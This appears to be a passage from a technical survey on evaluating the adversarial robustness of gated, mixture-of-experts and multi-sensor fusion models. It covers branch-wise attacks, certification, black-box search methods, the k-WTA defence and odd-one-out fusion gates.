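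Each problem is smooth because the jumps occur only between branches. With the choice fixed, $f_j$ is an ordinary network and PGD can follow its gradient. The constraint is also smooth if the evaluator writes it in terms of the gate's scores. A top-1 gate chooses stream $j$ when $a_j$ is larger than every other score, and those scores have useful gradients even though the final decision has none. A top-k gate chooses a set of streams when the lowest score in the set exceeds the highest score outside it. Rounding or a detached value inside a branch can still block the gradient, so the evaluator should check for both.

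One way to enforce the choice is a margin penalty. For a top-1 gate the objective becomes

$$L\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda \max\Big(0,\; \max_{k \ne j} a_k - a_j + m\Big),$$

where the small margin $m$ keeps the attack away from the boundary and $\lambda$ needs the same care as any penalty weight.

The alternative is projection, which moves the input back whenever the gate changes its choice. In the toy model this means cutting $d$ back to 2.6. A neural gate has no formula for how far to move the input back, but the evaluator can repeatedly halve the distance between the new input and the last one for which the gate chose $j$. Both inputs are within the budget, so every point on the line between them is too.

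The search also needs to start from an input for which the gate chooses $j$. If the clean input isn't one, the evaluator can ignore the task at first and raise $a_j$ relative to the other scores until the gate chooses $j$. If this fails, branch $j$ may be unreachable, meaning that no allowed input makes the gate choose it, but a failed search does not prove that.

Finally, the evaluator runs the complete model, with its real gate, on every candidate and keeps the most damaging one. An error in a branch counts only if the real gate chooses that branch for the same input.

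Some branches take very little compute to test under a single-source attack. If a branch leaves out the attacked stream, and that stream does not affect the other streams' weights, the branch gives the same output for every $\delta$. Suppose a top-1 gate chooses between camera, LiDAR and radar, and the attacker controls the camera. Only the camera branch needs PGD. The evaluator runs the other two once each on the clean input, and if the radar branch misses a car, the attacker only has to make the gate choose radar.

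*Triple Wins* (2020) uses an early form of this approach to attack networks that have $N$ possible outputs and use one of them for each input. It defines $N$ single attacks, one per output, and an average attack that raises the mean loss of all the outputs. A third version, the max-average attack, starts from the results of the single attacks. Each single attack uses only the loss of its own output, so it has no term to keep the network using that output.

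### The toy model, one branch at a time

The toy model's gate either keeps the camera or drops it. If it keeps the camera, $d$ is at most the threshold $\tau$ and the fused score is $1 - d/2$, so the lowest score is $1 - \tau/2$. If it drops the camera, the score is always 1.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Lowest $s$, camera kept | $s$, camera dropped | Can the car vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.05 | 1 | No |
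| 2.0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2.6 | −0.3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4.0 | −1 | gate never drops it | Yes |

PGD on the complete model, with a step of 0.9, gave the same scores at thresholds of 1.9 and 2.6. Attacking the branches separately distinguishes the two models, even with the same step. When the gate keeps the camera and the threshold is 2.6, the attack starts at 0, moves to 0.9 and 1.8, then overshoots to 2.7, and projection returns it to 2.6, where $s = -0.3$. When the threshold is 1.9, the attack ends at 1.9, where $s = 0.05$.

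The hard gate with the lower threshold gives real robustness, and the misleading result at 2.6 came from the stalled attack. A hard gate is therefore a reason to test a robustness claim more carefully, but not to reject it.

### How many choices there are

The number of branches depends on the gate's rule and on how often the model applies it.

| Gate | Number of choices | Example |
|---|---|---|
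| Separate threshold for each of $n$ streams | $2^n$ | 8 for three sensors |
| Top-1 of $n$ | $n$ | 3 for three sensors |
| Top-k of $n$ | $\binom{n}{k}$ | 21 for HydraFusion's pairs |
| Top-1 of $n$ for each of $m$ objects | $n^m$ | about $10^{95}$ for 200 objects and 3 decoders |

The first three are manageable, but per-object gates such as MoME's are not, because they choose a decoder for each candidate object and the number of combinations multiplies with every object. A gate that makes a new choice in every video frame has the same problem.

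If the attacker wants to hide one car, the evaluator can fix the decoder for that candidate alone and leave the rest to the real gate. With three decoders and 200 candidates, this takes 600 attacks instead of $10^{95}$. If the model lets candidates influence one another, this method could miss attacks that work by changing the decoders chosen for neighbouring candidates.

For a large top-k gate, the evaluator can start with the sets that differ from the clean choice by one swap. Tran Huu and colleagues' result on boundaries suggests that these are the easiest to reach. There are $k(n-k)$ of them, or 10 of HydraFusion's 21 pairs. Leaving out the other branches makes the search incomplete. Even a search of every branch gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because PGD can miss a successful attack within a branch.

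### A bound that ignores the gate

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need to know how the gate behaves. Let $R$ be the set of reachable branches. Dropping the constraint from each branch's problem can only raise its maximum, so

$$\max_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{j \in R}\; \max_{\delta} L\big(f_j(x+\delta), y\big).$$

If every reachable branch is correct on every allowed input, the complete model is correct too, because the gate can only choose a correct branch. The same is true of a soft gate that averages the branches' final class scores, since if every branch scores the right class highest, so does any weighted average. This guarantee does not extend to a soft gate that averages features, because the network after the gate might misclassify the blend.

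If the attacker in the toy model had a budget of 1.9 instead of 4, both branches would detect the car for every allowed $d$, so the threshold would not affect whether the car is detected.

However, the bound is too pessimistic with the full budget of 4 and a threshold of 1.9. The camera-kept branch fails the test because it scores −1 at $d = 4$, even though the gate never uses that branch there. The bound is least useful when the gate provides the protection. A model that passes is robust, but the test does not count any protection from its gate.

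An evaluator can also apply the bound with attacks instead of proofs, by attacking every branch without the constraint and counting an input as robust only if every attack fails. This figure will often be lower than the model's true robust accuracy, but it is not a guaranteed lower bound, because an attack on a branch may miss an adversarial example.

### Certified selection

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to an input can alter the model's answer. The share of inputs for which the answer is both correct and certified is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy, while its accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

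Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, use a hard gate to combine certificates with high accuracy. They pair a large, accurate network with a smaller one that is possible to certify, and a selector decides which of them handles each image. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, write the design as

$$F(x) = S(x)\, F_{\text{certify}}(x) + \big(1 - S(x)\big)\, F_{\text{core}}(x),$$

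where the selector $S(x)$ is 0 or 1. The selector can be a separate network, or a rule that picks the certifiable network when its output has low entropy, meaning that it is confident.

A certificate for the combined model requires two proofs. The first shows that the selector picks the certifiable network for every perturbation within the budget, so no other branch is reachable. The second shows that this network gives the right answer for all of those perturbations. If the selector could switch to the core network, the proof would have to cover that network too, and according to the documentation for the public code, eth-sri's *ACE*, certifying the core network is usually neither feasible nor successful.

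On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, Müller and colleagues report 90.1% accuracy on clean images and 27.5% certified accuracy. The model therefore classifies another 62.6% of the images correctly without a guarantee that it would do so under attack. The budget is only a quarter of the 8/255 common in attack studies.

The code can test the networks separately and combine the results. This gives exactly the same clean and certified accuracy as a joint test. For PGD, it gives two approximate lower bounds, one using attacks to decide which branches are reachable and the other using proofs. According to eth-sri, both are typically well below the accuracy under attack. This can happen when a branch fails only on inputs for which the gate would not choose it, as in the toy model with a threshold of 1.9.

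Horváth and colleagues extend the design to ImageNet with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. A large enough majority guarantees that the vote cannot change within a certain Euclidean distance of the image. They smooth both the selector and the certifiable network, and certify the smaller of the two distances. If the selector's vote is too close, the model returns the class both networks predict, or abstains if they disagree. When the networks agree, the selector's choice does not affect the result for that image, but their agreement does not certify the images around it.

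The next table shows how the selector's entropy threshold affects accuracy. The last two columns are for a certified distance of 1.0.

| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy | Selection certified | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100% | 42.2% |

Setting the threshold to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by only 3.4 points and certifies 28.2% of the images. Raising the threshold to 1.0, which sends every image to the certifiable network, adds 14 points of certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by another 22.8 points. The selector also has to be certified. At 0.1 it sends 45.0% of images to the certifiable network, but that choice is guaranteed out to a distance of 1.0 for only 31.8%.

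In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) study language models whose gates have far too many outcomes to list. One of their models picks 4 of 60 experts per token (roughly, a word) in each layer, which allows 487,635 choices. Their attacker may replace a limited number of words. When they required the chosen set of experts to stay exactly the same, they could not certify any input on a sentiment-classification dataset.

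Their solution is to certify that the choice stays within a larger pool of experts, restrict the model to that pool, and certify the restricted model's answer. With a pool of 12 experts, the procedure certified 64% of inputs, compared with 94% for a smoothing method that ignores routing. Attacks found counterexamples to 6.25% of its certificates and 32.98% of those from the method that ignores routing. The procedure roughly doubled the running time. Larger pools certified more inputs, but attacks then broke over 40% of the certificates.

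Those failure rates are a reason for caution, since a valid certificate should rarely fail. Smoothing does not require a continuous model, so routing may not be the only cause of the 32.98%. The new guarantee also covers only the experts chosen most often across a sentence, and an individual token may still use an expert outside that pool.

The idea of a pool could still help with gated fusion, where there are far fewer choices to check. If an evaluator can prove that the gate will never pick one of its three decoders during a camera attack, they need to certify only the other two.

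### Gates and branches that fail separately

In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often an attack changes the gate's choice and how often it fools the branch. Their model is an image classifier with a small gate, called a router, in each mixture-of-experts layer. The routers' choices together define a path through the network, and this path corresponds to a branch.

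They adversarially trained only the routers, keeping the other weights from standard training, and ran 50 steps of PGD on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They sorted the results into four groups by whether any router changed its choice and whether the model misclassified the image.

| | Model still correct | Model fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Routing unchanged | 31.74% | 44.53% |
| Routing changed | 5.90% | 17.83% |

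Chen and colleagues report the 31.74%, a total of 76.27% for unchanged routing, and a robust accuracy of 37.64%. The other three entries follow by subtraction.

Routing stayed intact in 76.27% of the attacks, yet more than half of those still fooled the model. An evaluator who checked only whether the gate kept its choice would have missed these successful attacks. The undefended model had a robust accuracy of 0%, so training the routers did help. But an adversarially trained dense network the size of a single pathway, with no routers, reached 47.68%.

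Chen and colleagues then adversarially trained the experts too. This made the whole model more robust but the routers less robust. A test of the gate can therefore go out of date when a developer retrains the branches, even if the gate's weights stay the same.

Their remedy, AdvMoE, alternates between training the routers and the experts. On a wide network, its robust accuracy was 55.73% under PGD, about five points above that of the small dense network. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 45.89% and its lead shrank to less than two points. The paper does not report an attack that fixes the pathway in advance.

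Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked the experts and the router separately on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four experts. Their expert attack changes the experts' input while holding the router's weights at their clean values. Their router attack does the reverse. In both cases, they then ran the attacked image through the complete model. The table gives the resulting robust accuracy.

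| Training | Attack method | Whole model | Experts | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PGD | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| Standard | AutoAttack | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial | PGD | 53.74% | 73.85% | 78.91% |

With standard training, the model had no defence, yet PGD on the whole model left accuracy at 52.54%. The expert attack, which held the router fixed during the search, lowered accuracy to 3.11%. The whole-model attack could have found any image that the expert attack found, so the 49-point gap measures how badly the whole-model search failed.

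After adversarial training the order reverses, and the whole-model attack does the most damage. Freezing the gate also weakened the attack on adaptive smoothing. An evaluator should therefore run both kinds of attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take the lowest of the three accuracies as the model's robustness. A stricter measure would count an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly under all three attacks.

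They also derive a robustness bound that shrinks if any expert with weight in the mixture is sensitive to its input, and conclude that training must strengthen every expert. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, apply the same reasoning to experts that specialise in different kinds of attack. An attacker could get an image routed to an expert that is weak against the attack used on it, so Zhang and Wang exclude candidate experts with poor worst-case robustness.

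An attack can change the gate's choice without changing the model's answer. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) attacked an image model that picks 2 of 32 experts for each image patch in its gated layers. The attacks changed many of these choices, yet the model made fewer errors than an ungated model that uses similar compute. The researchers suggest that experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs. Their theory supports this for a soft gate with two equally weighted experts, where the router's contribution to the model's sensitivity is proportional to the difference between the experts' outputs.

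Such similarity is less likely in gated fusion under a single-source attack. The camera branch receives the attacked image while the LiDAR branch receives clean points, so their outputs can be far apart at the boundary. In the toy model with a threshold of 2.6, they are −0.3 and 1. An evaluator can measure this difference by finding an input near the boundary and running both branches on it.

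## Searching when local gradients cannot be trusted

Attacking one branch at a time works when a gate has only a few choices. A per-object gate can have $10^{95}$ choices, and some networks make a hard selection in every layer, so an evaluator also needs search methods that can handle jumps without listing the branches. Some of these methods change the input, run the real model and compare the outputs. They don't need the gate's derivative, but they usually need many more runs of the model.

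### What a jump does to an average

In the hard-gated toy model, PGD got stuck at $d = 2.7$, just past the threshold of 2.6. The slope of the fused score $s$ is 0 there and −0.5 on the other side of the threshold. Averaging the gradients at many nearby points doesn't help, because each is 0 or −0.5 and their average is never positive. An attack that lowers $s$ needs a positive slope to move back to the vulnerable interval between 2.0 and 2.6.

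Comparing the scores at two points does give a positive slope. The score is −0.2 at $d = 2.4$ and 1 at $d = 3.0$, so the slope is $1.2/0.6 = +2.0$, and the attack reduces $d$.

The two estimates differ because of the jump. Let $\bar{s}(d)$ be the average of $s$ over all points within a distance $h$ of $d$. If the threshold lies inside that interval and $s$ jumps up by $J$ there, then

$$\bar{s}'(d) = \frac{s(d+h) - s(d-h)}{2h} = \big(\text{average of the slopes}\big) + \frac{J}{2h}.$$

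At $d = 2.7$ with $h = 0.3$, a third of the interval lies on the open side of the gate, so the average of the gradients is −0.17, which omits the jump of 1.3. The gradient of the average includes the jump, which adds 2.17 and brings the total to 2.0. With many inputs, the same extra term appears wherever the noise crosses a boundary, and it points straight across that boundary.

Code can easily miss the jump in the loss. If a program averages the loss over many noisy copies of the input and then backpropagates, it gets the average of the gradients at those copies, which leaves out the jump. To include it, the program has to estimate the gradient from the loss values themselves.

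### Choosing the span

The result depends on $h$, the span on each side of the current input. For each of several spans, the table shows the slope at $d = 2.7$ and where an attack settles if it uses that span throughout.

| Span $h$ | Slope at $d = 2.7$ | Settles near | Real $s$ there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.7 (stuck) | 1 |
| 0.15 | +4.25 | 2.45 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | +2.0 | 2.3 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | +0.88 | 2.0 | 0 |
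| 1.0 | +0.43 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

A span of 0.05 compares 2.65 with 2.75, where the gate is shut at both points. A span of 1.0 gives the correct direction at first, but the attack then backs away too far, to a point where the model detects the car again. The span must therefore be larger than the distance to the boundary (0.1 here) and no larger than the width of the vulnerable region (0.6).

An evaluator knows neither distance for a real model, but can start with a span comparable to the attack budget and shrink it as the search proceeds. Plotting the loss along the line from the stuck input to the clean one also shows how far away the first jump is. The attack should save every successful query within the budget, since the point at 2.4 already makes the car vanish.

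Random noise can be too weak to reach a gate's boundary even when its size per pixel seems large. Suppose a gate's score depends equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A PGD step that moves every value in the direction that raises the score changes the score about 55 times as much as typical random noise of the same size per value, because most of the random changes cancel out. PGD can therefore overshoot a boundary by too much for random noise to get back across it.

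If the gate's score has a usable gradient, the evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing the loss at two points along that gradient, one on each side of the current input. The comparison takes two runs of the model and can reach across a distant boundary. It estimates the slope in only one direction, so the attack still needs ordinary gradients to change the features.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

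The simplest general method is finite differences. It raises and lowers each input value in turn and estimates each slope as

$$\frac{L(x + h\,v_i) - L(x - h\,v_i)}{2h},$$

where $v_i$ changes only value $i$. One gradient takes two queries, or runs of the model, per input value. That is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 8.6 million for a colour camera image of 1600 by 900 pixels.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead change all the values at once in random directions. With $m$ directions $u_j$ drawn from a normal distribution, the estimate is

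$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2hm}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[L(x + h u_j) - L(x - h u_j)\big]\,u_j.$$

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of the loss after smoothing with normal noise of standard deviation $h$, so it includes the effect of jumps in the loss. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses the same formula but sets each entry of $u_j$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Both methods take two queries per direction, and PGD can use either estimate in place of the backpropagated gradient.

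Liu, Li and Qian point out that evolution strategies tend to have high variance in high dimensions and so need many samples. For a loss that is close to linear, the cosine of the angle between the NES estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{m/(m+n+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of sampled directions and $n$ is the number of input values. With 10,000 directions, the cosine is 0.87 for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.05 for the camera image.

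*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues) proposes ways to keep the number of queries from growing with input size. One is to change pixels in groups. An attack on the camera image could adjust a 16-by-9 grid of colour patches, which has only 432 values, but it would miss attacks that need finer patterns.

All these methods need a loss that changes when the input changes. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) note in *Beware the Black-Box* that a form of gradient masking can also neutralise score-based attacks, which use the model's output scores. Saturated or rounded probabilities would have this effect, so an evaluator with full access should use the scores before the final softmax.

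### Random search

The Square attack also uses scores, but it doesn't estimate a gradient. At each step it picks a random square in the image and shifts the colours inside it to the edge of the budget. It keeps the change if the loss improves and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink as the search continues. Each attempt takes one query. AutoAttack uses Square as its query-only attack and allows it 5,000 queries per image by default.

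Square Attack can cross a gate's boundary because it makes large changes and evaluates them only by the resulting score. It suits camera images, and an evaluator could adapt it to LiDAR by moving or deleting random clusters of points. On a flat region, however, every failed attempt gets the same score, so the scores can't guide the search until an attempt happens to cross the boundary.

Square tends to use the whole budget, which is a particular problem with gated models because a gate may reject full-strength changes but let weaker ones through. Running the attack at several smaller budgets as well can find these weaker changes, and any that succeed still count because they are within the original budget.

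A failed score-based attack is weak evidence of robustness. *GSBAK* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing score-based attacks often fail too often and need too many queries, particularly when the allowed change is small.

### Attacks that use only the decision

A decision-based attack needs only the model's final answer, such as whether it reports the car. HopSkipJump, a well-known example, starts from an input that the model already gets wrong. It repeatedly halves the distance to the clean input until it reaches the edge of the region where the attack works. There it tries $m$ small random changes and computes

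$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\,u_j,$$

where $c_j$ is $+1$ if the model is wrong after change $u_j$ and $-1$ if it is right. The attack moves in this direction, further into the region of wrong answers, and then halves its way back towards the clean input. A full run typically takes thousands of queries or more. Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, describes another approach, evolutionary algorithms, which researchers have used for their good performance in black-box optimisation.

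On the toy model, an attack that starts at $d = 2.3$ finds the edge at $d = 2.0$, the smallest disturbance that hides the car. Researchers often start from heavy noise or an unrelated image, but a gate might shut out either one and leave the model's answer correct. A camera image of the same road without the car is a better starting point, because the gate may still accept it.

| Method | What it needs | Queries | When to use it on a gated model |
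|---|---|---|---|
| Difference along the gate score's gradient | Loss and gate score | 2 per step | A few gates with usable scores |
| Finite differences | Loss | 2 per input value per step | Small inputs, such as a short list of radar points |
| NES or SPSA | Loss | 2 per random direction per step | Many jumps close together |
| Square attack | Loss | 1 per attempt, thousands in total | Quick independent check on a camera stream |
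| Decision-based attack | Final answer | Thousands or more in total | Scores that are saturated, rounded or unavailable |

### k-winners-take-all

The clearest test of these ideas comes from a defence that creates jumps on purpose. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces the activation function in an image classifier, which each layer applies to its outputs. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and is continuous. The replacement, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps the $k$ largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero.

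Suppose a layer passes on only its $k$ largest values, with $k = 2$, and computes 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49. A tiny change to the image can swap the order of the last two, so that the layer passes on the third value instead of the second. The next layer weights these two values differently, so its output jumps. A top-k gate follows the same rule, but here there are too many branches to attack each one separately, since a layer that keeps 100 of 1,000 values can do so in more than $10^{139}$ ways.

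Xiao and colleagues say they want adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". They prove that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, even small changes to the input almost always alter which values the layer keeps. They also argue that BPDA would fail because it would need a smooth approximation of every layer, and the errors would accumulate.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a budget of about 8/255, for networks that keep a tenth of each layer's values. Each robust accuracy is the lowest across the attacks they ran.

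| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% |

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives the last figure as 50.0% and tests both k-WTA models. Its first attack ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated sharply without reliably getting worse for the model, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

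They then plotted the loss close to clean images. It stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and stayed constant again as the input changed by no more than 0.1%. A gradient describes the slope of one plateau, but not the jumps at its edges.

Their final attack estimated each gradient from 20,000 noisy copies of the image, with a noise standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the attack budget. It ran for 100 steps, using two million noisy copies per image. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the model with standard training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

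The paper describes this attack as using finite differences over a larger region, but the printed formula averages backpropagated gradients, which omit the jumps. The formula may be a misprint, because it also divides by the noise's standard deviation, as a finite-difference estimate would.

Later researchers have interpreted the attack in both ways. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for an attack library, adapts it using finite differences instead of backpropagation. Mahmood and colleagues describe it as a white-box attack with a special averaging technique. The paper does not make clear which version produced the results. Both figures are still evidence against the defence, because the attack fooled the real models, but an evaluator reusing the method should try both versions.

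Two smaller tests also showed that the defence's robustness figure was inflated. Pintor and colleagues measured 67% robust accuracy on 100 images with the original attack. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, lowered this to 35% with one loss and 28% with another. They lowered it to 9% by averaging over 2,000 noisy points, running more steps and keeping the best input found. Their checks showed that some of these attacks still had not converged.

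The SecML-Torch tutorial is only illustrative because it uses just five images. Ordinary PGD fooled the model on none of them, and PGD that kept the best input it found succeeded on two. The attack succeeded on four when it used finite differences from 300 samples per step.

Pintor and colleagues also offer a quick test for a jagged loss. It measures the loss at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 from an image, and raises a warning if the average relative change is at least 10%. The test flagged k-WTA on all ten images they tried, but it could easily miss a single fusion gate. At $d = 2.7$ in the toy model, the nearest jump is 0.1 away, so the loss looks perfectly flat within that radius.

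### Why adversarial training made things worse

Adversarial training with ReLU gave 43.6% robust accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests, while the same kind of training with k-WTA gave 0.16% under the stronger attack. A better attack might also lower the ReLU figure, but ReLU does not create the jumps that made PGD fail on k-WTA.

Adversarial training can only be as good as the attack it uses. If the model's gradients are masked, the attack produces training images that are barely harder than images with random noise. The model learns to handle those but is never trained on the strong attacks it will face later. Testing it with the same weak attack then gives a high score.

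*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found several defences that weakened adversarial training in this way, as thermometer encoding had in 2018. The paper also suggests that k-WTA's jumps may create new adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confident and correct.

The same problem could affect a fusion model trained with PGD through a hard gate. The attack would stall whenever the gate shut, so the model would be trained on few of the weaker disturbances that keep the gate open. Training with an attack that can cross the gate's boundary avoids this but takes more compute.

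### Attacks from a separately trained model

Xiao and colleagues tested black-box attacks only by transfer, generating adversarial images on a separate network and trying them on k-WTA models. Accuracy was 62.6% for the model with standard training and 73.4% for the one with adversarial training. Because white-box attacks lowered accuracy more, Xiao and colleagues saw no sign of the masking that other defences had shown.

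That comparison is weak evidence, because an attack transfers well only if the two models are very similar. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that networks with the same architecture can learn quite different internal representations when they start from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Transferring attacks from a smoothed copy of the same model is a much stronger test, because the copy keeps the original weights.

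Gates also make it harder for attacks to transfer between models. Suppose an independently trained copy of the toy model has a threshold of 3.2 instead of 2.6. The best attack on the copy is $d = 3.2$, where the copy's score is −0.6, but the original model's gate is already shut there, so the original model reports the car.

Mahmood and colleagues compared ordinary transfer attacks with a more adaptive kind, in which the attacker queries the defence, uses its outputs as labels to train a substitute network, and then attacks the substitute. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one of these adaptive attacks, for k-WTA without adversarial training and for an undefended network.

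| How the attacker trains the substitute | Undefended | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, all training images | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Model's answers, 1% of training images | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| Model's answers, 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| Model's answers, 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| Model's answers, all | 25.9% | 13.5% |

When the attacker uses the original labels, k-WTA gives no measurable protection. When the attacker learns from the model's own answers and has at least a quarter of the training images, k-WTA does much worse than no defence. Part of that gap may come from the k-WTA network's clean accuracy, which was about five points lower than the undefended network's. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to software differences.

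They left out attacks that only query the model, because even a little randomness can defeat such attacks. But k-WTA and deterministic fusion gates have no randomness, so evaluators should test them with query-based attacks as well as transfer attacks.

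## What tests of gated sensor fusion have shown

Most of what researchers know about attacking gates comes from image classifiers, which have no clean second input to fall back on. A fusion gate still has a clean input when only one source is attacked, but few people have tested whether that is enough to protect the model. The most relevant published test is by Yang and colleagues, who built a gate to resist single-source attacks and then attacked the complete model through it. Designers of later gated detectors have mostly tested them against sensor faults and bad weather.

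### The odd-one-out network

Yang and colleagues' model takes three streams, each with its own encoder. A small network compares the three features and outputs four probabilities: one for each stream being the odd one out, and one for all three being clean. Alongside it are four fusion operations. Three of them each leave out one stream and combine the other two, and the fourth combines all three. For a camera, LiDAR and stereo depth, the fused feature is

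$$z = o_{\text{cam}}\, z_{-\text{cam}} + o_{\text{lidar}}\, z_{-\text{lidar}} + o_{\text{stereo}}\, z_{-\text{stereo}} + o_{\text{none}}\, z_{\text{all}},$$

where the $o$ values are the probabilities and $z_{-\text{cam}}$ is the feature computed without the camera. With $k$ streams there are $k+1$ operations. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the camera being the odd one out and 0.1 to all streams being clean. The camera can then affect the result only through the remaining tenth of the sum and through the probabilities themselves.

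This design has a separate small network for each combination of sensors, so one part of the model learns to work without the camera, another without LiDAR, and so on. An ordinary gate reduces a sensor stream's weight, and the later layers process what remains.

The encoders come from a model trained on clean data, and their weights stay fixed. For each training example, Yang and colleagues attack each stream in turn, using the complete model, including its gate. They then update the gate and the fusion operations with the usual task loss and a second loss that rewards the gate for identifying the attacked stream. In the driving model, this trains 6.8 million parameters and leaves 201 million fixed.

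### Results under attack

Yang and colleagues ran tests on three tasks. On KITTI, a driving dataset, the model draws 2D boxes around objects using a camera image, a LiDAR depth image and a depth map computed from stereo views. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person kitchen videos, it identifies the action from the picture, the motion between frames and the sound. On CMU-MOSI, a set of film-review clips, it predicts the speaker's sentiment from text, video and audio. They attacked one stream at a time, using ten-step white-box PGD for every stream except text, where they replaced one word per sentence.

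The first table shows average precision for cars on KITTI at moderate difficulty.

| Fusion method | Clean | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary gate, robust training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out with a random gate | 90.1 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
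| Oracle | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The ordinary gate follows the 2018 design by Kim, Koh and colleagues, but is trained on attacked inputs instead of simple corruptions. The oracle is a set of two-stream models, each trained without one of the sensors. It represents a gate that always correctly identifies which stream the attacker has changed.

The second table gives the percentage of actions named correctly on EPIC-Kitchens.

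| Fusion method | Clean | Picture attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary gate, robust training | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Odd-one-out | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Oracle | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

Extra sensors alone gave almost no protection. With concatenation, one attacked stream determined the output even though the other two were clean, and on these two tasks the undefended models did not do significantly better than a single-sensor model under the same attack. Attacks computed on a single-sensor model transferred to the undefended fusion models, so an attacker did not need to know how the streams were combined.

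On KITTI, the protection comes from the trained odd-one-out network. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a gate that guessed at random but kept the fusion model, precision under attack fell to between 1 and 18. On EPIC-Kitchens it fell to zero for every stream. On the sentiment task, two-way accuracy was higher with the trained gate than with the random gate under attacks on video (69.9% vs. 61.7%) and text (66.1% vs. 63.0%), but slightly lower under attacks on audio (73.2% vs. 74.5%).

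### Why the streams need to overlap

The next table shows how often the trained gate correctly identified which stream, if any, was under attack. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Dataset | Clean | First stream | Second stream | Third stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (camera, LiDAR, stereo) | 96.2% | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| EPIC-Kitchens (picture, motion, sound) | 66.8% | 73.4% | 88.6% | 84.7% |
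| CMU-MOSI (audio, video, text) | 94.8% | 95.3% | 91.2% | 86.4% |

The KITTI streams largely give the same information about where objects are, so if two of them place a car in one spot and the third does not, the third stands out. The kitchen streams overlap less. The sound of running water may come from a tap outside the picture, so disagreement is often not a sign of an attack, and the gate gives the wrong answer on a third of clean inputs.

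Overlap also limits how well even a perfect gate can do. Without the camera, the KITTI oracle scored only about three points below concatenation on clean data. Without the picture, the EPIC-Kitchens oracle scored 21.9%, compared with 30.2% for concatenation on clean data. The odd-one-out model reached 94% of the oracle's score against camera attacks on KITTI, but 77% against picture attacks on EPIC-Kitchens.

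Yang and colleagues studied only models with at least three streams. Many camera-LiDAR and camera-radar detectors have only two, which is too few to tell which one is wrong, so the KITTI result provides little evidence about them.

### Limits of the ten-step test

The gate is soft, and the attack differentiated through it, so the zero gradient of a hard gate does not directly explain these results. The attack code also works, since it reduced the random-gate version's performance to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues report that their model also outperformed the alternatives against transferred, targeted and feature-level attacks.

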